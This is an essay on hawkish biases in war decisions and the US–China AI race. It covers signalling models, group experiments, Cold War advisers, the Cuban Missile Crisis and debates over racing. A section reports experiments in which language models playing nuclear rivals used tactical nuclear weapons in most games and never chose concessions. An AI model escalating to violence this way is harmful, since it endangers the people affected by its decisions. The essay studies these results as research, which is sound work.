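Even if hawks do win more arguments than they should, the cause could be something other than the seven biases. Caplan complains that Kahneman and Renshon never mention social desirability bias, the tendency to say what sounds good to others. "Let's stand up for our country" sounds better than admitting that the other side may have reasonable grievances. Hanson credits Caplan with a similar idea, that hawkish talk signals loyalty. An adviser who privately doubts that an attack will succeed may keep quiet so that his colleagues don't question his patriotism. If this kind of social pressure is the main reason hawks win, people should be noticeably more dovish in private than in meetings.

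Elections could have the same effect. *A Model of Conflict and Leadership* (Bandyopadhyay, Chattopadhyay and Oak, 2022) sets out to explain hawkish policies without assuming that anyone is too optimistic. In the model, a leader decides how much disputed land to keep and how much to give to an insurgent group. The more he keeps, the more violence follows, but a skilled leader can limit the harm. Voters see how much land he keeps but not how skilled he is, and they re-elect him if he keeps enough.

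A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this produces policies that are too tough. Keeping y units of land is worth y to voters and leaders alike, but the violence does them harm worth y²/4 under a skilled leader and y²/2 under an unskilled one. A skilled leader would ideally keep 2 units, where y − y²/4 is highest, and voters would want him to. But an unskilled leader can also keep 2 units. Suppose that staying in office is worth 1 to him and that any replacement is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. If 2 units were enough for re-election, he would get 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 by bluffing, compared with at most about 0.67 by accepting defeat. Bluffing is worthwhile for him until the amount required reaches about 2.29 units, so the skilled leader has to keep at least that much to prove that he is skilled. His policy is then tougher than either he or the voters would like, even though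 everyone has judged the harm from violence correctly.

The model also gives natural hawks an advantage. They value the land more, so they find it easier to meet the voters' standard, and voters can't always distinguish them from leaders who are good at managing conflict. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues cite some evidence that fits the model. Dovish leaders barred by term limits from running again start fewer conflicts, on average, than doves who can run again, while hawks show no such difference.

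If this is why hawks win, making leaders better judges of risk won't help much, because the leaders in the model are already good judges. Voters might do better if a neutral body such as the United Nations proposed the settlement and the leader committed in advance to accepting it. The explanation applies less well to dictatorships, and it depends on voters treating toughness as a sign of competence. Voters who had just lived through a disastrous war might treat it as a sign of incompetence.

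### Whether groups correct the biases

Leaders usually consult other people before they go to war, so individual errors might cancel out in discussion. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three large online experiments. Some participants decided alone, some in groups without a leader and some in groups with one.

The first experiment tested risk seeking in losses. Participants chose between a safe and a risky option in a rescue scenario, which the experimenters described in terms of either gains or losses. Groups were no better than individuals at resisting the risky option when the scenario was described in terms of losses. Joshua Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette (*Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?*, 2022) that groups seem to do worse in some contexts.

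Discussion can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but majority voting can amplify a bias that most people share. Suppose that 65% of people take the gamble when they hear about losses and 32% when they hear about gains, a difference of 33 percentage points. If groups of three decide by majority vote, and nobody changes their mind, about 72% of groups will gamble in the first case and 24% in the second, a difference of 48 points, even though no individual has become more biased.

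The second experiment tested the intentionality bias, which is not on Kahneman and Renshon's list. It is the tendency to think an act more likely to be deliberate because its results were bad. In Kertzer's example, we think nothing of a stranger brushing past us in the street, but we suspect an attack if he slams into us. In the experiment, judging in a group did not significantly reduce this tendency, whether or not the group had a leader.

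Some of this increase in suspicion may be reasonable. Suppose that 30% of incidents at a border are deliberate, and that deliberate ones kill someone half the time and accidents a fifth of the time. After a fatal incident, an objective observer should raise the chance that it was deliberate from 30% to about 52%. An increase in suspicion is a bias only if it is larger than the deaths justify. Still, discussion doesn't seem to remove whatever bias there is.

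The third experiment tested reactive devaluation. The team concluded that groups are just as susceptible to the three biases as individuals are, and that putting a leader in charge makes no significant improvement.

Kertzer and colleagues found that diverse groups were about as biased as more homogeneous ones, and slightly more prone to disagreement.

All the participants were ordinary citizens, who don't have a government's intelligence reports or years of experience with a particular adversary. Expertise may not protect leaders much, since the officials Friedman studied were badly overconfident, but these experiments tested different errors. A bigger problem is that the risky option in the rescue scenario is not an act of aggression. A leader who is losing might gamble on a new offensive or on a surprise peace offer that could end his career. Kertzer suggested to the Harvard Gazette that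 setbacks in Ukraine might make Vladimir Putin more willing to take military risks, and that consulting a group probably wouldn't restrain him. That may be right, but the rescue experiment shows only a greater willingness to gamble, not a preference for military gambles.

The experiments count against the rival explanation that these biases come only from politics. People who decided alone, with no voters to impress and no need to prove their loyalty to colleagues, still took more risks when they heard about losses and saw more intent behind acts with bad results. Politics may still strengthen these biases.

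### Hawkish advisers and real decisions

Kahneman and Renshon originally described a leader listening to a hawk and a dove. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, looked for the influence of such advisers in the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated the hawkishness of the 1,134 speakers from their biographies, since many had long been dead and the group couldn't be surveyed. To do this, they used Cold War surveys of other members of the foreign policy elite to work out how hawkishness varied with traits such as party, education and military service.

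Speakers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend force or confrontation than those at the 20th. The advice also seems to have influenced decisions. The team identified 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual (anything from a threat to the use of force) and 248 cooperative. They averaged the advisers' hawkishness in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. With other factors held constant, moving from the least to the most hawkish group of advisers raised the expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting from 0.136 to 0.420. The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference (0.262 against 0.278), but the sample included only eight presidents, so one unusual president could distort that result.

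A president who had already decided to be tough might have invited hawks to the meeting. Jost and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for the topics under discussion and by comparing meetings within the same administration. They also ran a separate analysis based only on who held the senior posts each month, and found that the United States was involved in more militarised disputes when its senior advisers were more hawkish. These checks are weaker evidence than randomly assigning advisers would provide, but they make it less likely that presidents were just choosing people who agreed with them.

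The study is good evidence that advisers sway presidents, but much weaker evidence that hawks have an unfair advantage over doves. Rathbun and colleagues nevertheless cite it as showing that hawks tend to prevail. Nearly three-quarters of the decisions were conflictual, but they concerned adversaries during the Cold War, and an objective observer might have approved of many of them. The advisers' effect would look the same if doves were as persuasive as hawks, because meetings dominated by doves produced fewer conflictual decisions, just as meetings dominated by hawks produced more. To test Kahneman and Renshon's claim, researchers would need to find cases in which a hawk and a dove had equally good arguments, and count how often the president sided with the hawk.

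## Nuclear crises and the race to build AI

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The Cuban Missile Crisis is a hard case for Kahneman and Renshon because the hawks lost the argument. On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His advisers, known as ExComm, first considered an air strike, which Kennedy also leaned towards, and the military chiefs pressed for an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

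The hawks' advice was worse than anyone in Washington knew. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, writes that the chiefs recommended an invasion without taking into account that Soviet troops in Cuba might have short-range nuclear weapons. The troops had about 100 warheads for them and would probably have used some. On 26 October the director of the CIA showed Kennedy a photograph of a launcher that could fire nuclear rockets, but nobody followed it up, and American officials learned of the warheads only in 1992. Morgan thinks the chiefs didn't look for reasons against an invasion because they wanted one. The result was the kind of optimism Kahneman and Renshon describe.

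Kennedy and his advisers also misread Khrushchev's motives. They first suspected a plot to force the West out of Berlin, which Khrushchev never mentioned during the crisis. According to Morgan, he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and to narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons. The United States had about 27,000 and the Soviet Union about 3,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. The Americans saw his bullying and missed the weakness behind it, as the attribution error would predict. Khrushchev, however, was too hopeful about his rival rather than too suspicious. He had put up with American missiles in Turkey, so he assumed Kennedy would put up with Soviet ones in Cuba.

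Morgan uses prospect theory to explain why Khrushchev took the risk of sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. His farm reforms had failed, his missile programme was far behind, and he feared losing Cuba. When Kennedy warned him in September against sending offensive weapons, Khrushchev added more nuclear warheads to the shipment. An unbiased leader might also have been tempted, since the missiles would have at least doubled the number of Soviet warheads able to reach the United States. But they were a poor way to protect Cuba. Several aides and Cuban officials urged Khrushchev to announce a defence pact and send only conventional weapons, which might have deterred an invasion without provoking one.

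Having time to deliberate helped restrain the Americans. ExComm met in secret for six days before Kennedy announced the blockade, and support for an air strike faded as members examined the details. The general in charge of tactical air power told Kennedy that even a large strike would destroy only 90–95% of the missiles. That would have left two to four of the 36 medium-range missiles, each with a one-megaton warhead. The shift away from force fits Rathbun and colleagues' finding that people choose more forceful responses when they have to answer quickly.

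Kennedy also kept asking what Khrushchev wanted, and he was willing to overrule his advisers. On 27 October they had two letters from Khrushchev to consider. The first offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and the second also demanded the removal of the American missiles in Turkey. Most of ExComm wanted to answer only the first. Kennedy knew that the missiles in Turkey were obsolete. He had kept them there in 1961 because removing them might look weak, but he promised to withdraw them once he could do so secretly. This suggests that his main difficulty was how the concession would look, not loss aversion.

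On the same day, a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy had said he would respond to such an attack by bombing the site responsible, but he held back. Khrushchev had in fact forbidden his forces to shoot at the planes. A president who assumed the attack was deliberate might have started a war.

Doves still suffered for their views. *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a conference paper, argues that the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser because he favoured a peaceful settlement without a blockade. Kennedy hid the Turkish bargain from most of his advisers. The crisis is an exception to the rule that hawks win, but it involved many of the errors that Kahneman and Renshon describe and the social pressure that Caplan and Hanson describe.

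### Leaders whom nobody contradicts

Rose McDermott, one of the political scientists behind the 2006 wargame, worries about nuclear-armed leaders who face less opposition than Kennedy did. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026), she argues that biases matter most under personalist leaders, whose power depends on themselves more than on institutions. Such leaders choose advisers for loyalty, and they have learned from past success to trust their instincts.

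McDermott discusses four biases, which overlap only partly with Kahneman and Renshon's seven. Overconfidence is one of the positive illusions and is closely related to the planning fallacy, which is underestimating the time and cost of one's own projects. Her example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to win in Ukraine in three days. The illusion of validity is putting too much faith in a prediction because the evidence makes a good story. In a study by Scott Plous, people thought a nuclear war that grew out of a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, which cannot be true because the second includes the first. The prominence effect is the tendency to let the value that is easiest to defend, such as national security, override all others when justifying a decision.

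The prominence effect helps hawks, but the illusion of validity can help either side. One of McDermott's examples is Donald Trump, who said in late 2025 that Chinese military exercises around Taiwan didn't worry him because he had a great relationship with Xi Jinping. Her argument about personalist leaders is plausible, but she doesn't test it by comparing their judgments with those of elected leaders. Elected leaders can avoid dissent too. When Jimmy Carter was planning to rescue the American hostages in Iran, he held the decisive meetings while Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state and the plan's main opponent, was away.

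McDermott recommends checklists that leaders practise before a crisis, though she expects that the leaders who need them most will be the least likely to use them. She thinks AI could help with this training, but she warns against letting it make the decisions, because it would repeat human errors on a larger scale.

### Language models as decision-makers

Kenneth Payne of King's College London has run two experiments that bear on this warning. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), he collected 2,550 decisions from GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning). Each scenario offered a safe option, a moderately risky one and a very risky one, all with the same average result. He described each scenario once as a chance to gain and once as a threat of loss.

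In a maritime crisis and a border dispute, the safe option was to negotiate and the moderately risky one was to match the rival. The models matched the rival about 75% of the time in both cases when the scenario described losses, but only 45% of the time in the maritime crisis and 32% in the border dispute when it described gains. They almost never escalated further. In a dispute over a trade route they mostly negotiated either way, and in a decision about a career they were *more* cautious when facing losses. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models only the mathematics, without the story. He concludes that the models absorbed the bias from how people write about particular subjects.

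In these military scenarios, unlike Kertzer and colleagues' rescue scenario, the riskier choice was also the more forceful one. That makes the result more relevant to hawks and doves but harder to interpret. Describing a loss may lead a model to take more risks, or just to treat force as more appropriate.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides chose at the same time from actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

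GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. This looks like risk seeking in losses, since a player who is behind near a deadline faces certain defeat. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, a simulated accident replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one.

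The models misjudged each other in different directions. GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be less aggressive than they were, Gemini expected them to be more aggressive, and Claude's forecasts showed very little bias either way. So the models could be warlike without overestimating the threat. Their refusal to concede may partly reflect the game, which always had a winner and a loser. Newer models have replaced those used in both experiments, and neither experiment is direct evidence about human leaders.

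### Races against rivals who were not racing

Misjudging a rival can also do harm long before a crisis, if a country rushes to build a weapon that its rival isn't building. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two such cases. Many of the scientists who built the American atomic bomb joined the project because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Germany had decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942, because a bomb would take three or four years and the war effort needed the materials and workers elsewhere. In the late 1950s American experts feared a "missile gap". They expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, but a 1961 intelligence estimate put the number at four, compared with about 40 for the United States.

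The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon had already closed the American programme, but the Soviet Union expected the Americans to cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Belfield also mentions errors in the other direction. American officials thought the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Readers objected that he had focused on cases that suited his argument. He replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and hadn't tried to show that overestimates are more common. He also agreed that the atomic scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. Even a 10% chance that Hitler would be the only leader with a bomb could have justified the project.

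Continuing these races after the errors came to light is harder to defend. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the bomb project when he learned in 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. The United States didn't slow its missile programme after the 1961 estimate. Misperception may have started the races, but they continued for other reasons, perhaps the escalation of commitment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, or the interests of people whose jobs and budgets depended on them.

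*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a shorter version of the argument published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that such mistakes may be especially likely with AI because software is hard to inspect and progress is easy to fake. It attributes the mistakes to "cognitive and cultural biases" without specifying which ones.

### The biases in the AI race

Writers on the rivalry between the United States and China describe behaviour that resembles several of Kahneman and Renshon's biases. They don't usually name the biases, so the links in this section are inferences.

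The attribution error would lead each country to see the other's AI programme as a bid for domination and its own as a response to pressure. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, who reviewed the case for racing, notes that the commission cited no evidence that China intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. He found that the Chinese government seemed mostly interested in particular uses of AI. The suspicion could still be right, since a government planning a secret programme would not announce it.

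Because of the illusion of transparency, an American official who sees limits on selling advanced chips to China as defensive may assume that China sees them that way too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes how the limits may look from Beijing. He quotes the White House's aim of "global AI dominance" and a statement by the AI company Anthropic that the United States should use export controls to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. He calls China's insecurity rational and thinks China might respond by taking control of the trade through Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. If he is right, the illusion explains only part of the problem, because China may understand American intentions quite well and still feel threatened by them.

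Pseudo-certainty could make the argument for racing seem stronger than it is. People often argue that if superintelligence comes, the first country to build it wins. Mateusz separates several claims in this argument, including that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States could build such a system soon, and that racing is still the best policy once rivals respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a race there is a 40% chance that somebody soon builds AI that gives decisive power and, if somebody does, a 50% chance that China is first. The overall chance of Chinese domination is then 20%. If racing cuts China's chance of being first to 30% but raises the chance that anyone builds such a system to 80%, the overall chance rises to 24%. Someone who considers only the world in which superintelligence arrives would think that racing had made America safer.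 But this mistake disappears if superintelligence will almost certainly arrive soon whatever the United States does.

Reactive devaluation might explain some of Washington's hostility to Chinese proposals for governing AI. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025. It began with 29 countries in July 2026 and had 38 a month later, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The State Department then drafted a letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) reports that the draft told them to "choose deliberately" and warned that joining the Chinese framework would probably exclude them from the American-led coalition. An American official doubted that a country could be a trusted partner in one group while belonging to the other, according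 to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) was just as dismissive of the American plan, calling it coercive and doomed to fail.

None of this shows that either government would have preferred the same terms if someone else had proposed them. The Trump administration has told Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI at home, so it might reject strict international rules whoever proposed them. A better test would be to show American and Chinese officials the same proposal and vary only the country named as its author, as Stillinger did with the plan for nuclear cuts.

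### Whether racing is rational

Two unbiased governments could still end up in a race if they face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that the real incentives look like this. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that people can race even when going fast isn't in their interest. She compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city doesn't have a good enough reason to join in just because other cities are doing it.

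Her argument can change the game. Suppose that if any country races, there is a 20% chance of losing control of the AI, in which case each country would lose 10 and gain nothing.

| This country | Its rival | Value with no risk of disaster | Value with a 20% risk if anyone races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 1.2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −2 |
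| Races | Races | 1 | −1.2 |

With the risk of disaster included, a country should hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) and racing is worth 1.2p − 1.2(1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above about 31%. A leader who puts the chance at 20% will race, even if an objective observer would put it at 40% and hold back. Hawkish biases can therefore determine whether a leader races in this game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where even a leader who fully trusted the rival would race. If a second racer increased the risk of disaster from 20% to more than about 27%, holding back would be better even against a rival who was certain to race.

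The political scientist Sarah Kreps also thinks misperception is the main danger, but she draws the opposite conclusion about speed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the riskiest period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. Faster development would shorten that period, and AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Her argument depends on governments being able to see some of each other's progress, for example from published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She admits that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it.

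In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. He notes that leading companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, while outside testing now lasts from a few days to a few weeks. Most of the stability that Kreps hopes for comes from openness, which countries could also practise while developing AI more slowly. She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expects AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and if he is right, little of the uncertain period is left to shorten.

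### Incentives or misperception

The disagreement is about how much of the race comes from real incentives and how much from each side's mistakes about the other. Some evidence could help separate the two. Belfield suggests watching whether a rival's best researchers stop publishing, where it puts its computing power and how much its government spends. If China turned out to be doing much less than American officials believed, misperception would explain more of the race.

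A better test would be what each government did if it could verify that the other had stopped. A government racing only out of fear should then slow down, while one that wanted the advantage for itself would carry on. The American aim of global dominance and the missile programme that continued after 1961 both suggest that some of the racing would go on even with better information.

It may become harder over time to tell whether misperception started the race. As Mateusz warns, an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese one it was meant to beat. Each side's suspicions would then be correct, even if they had been wrong at the start. Historians would need records of what each government believed about the other before it committed to the race.
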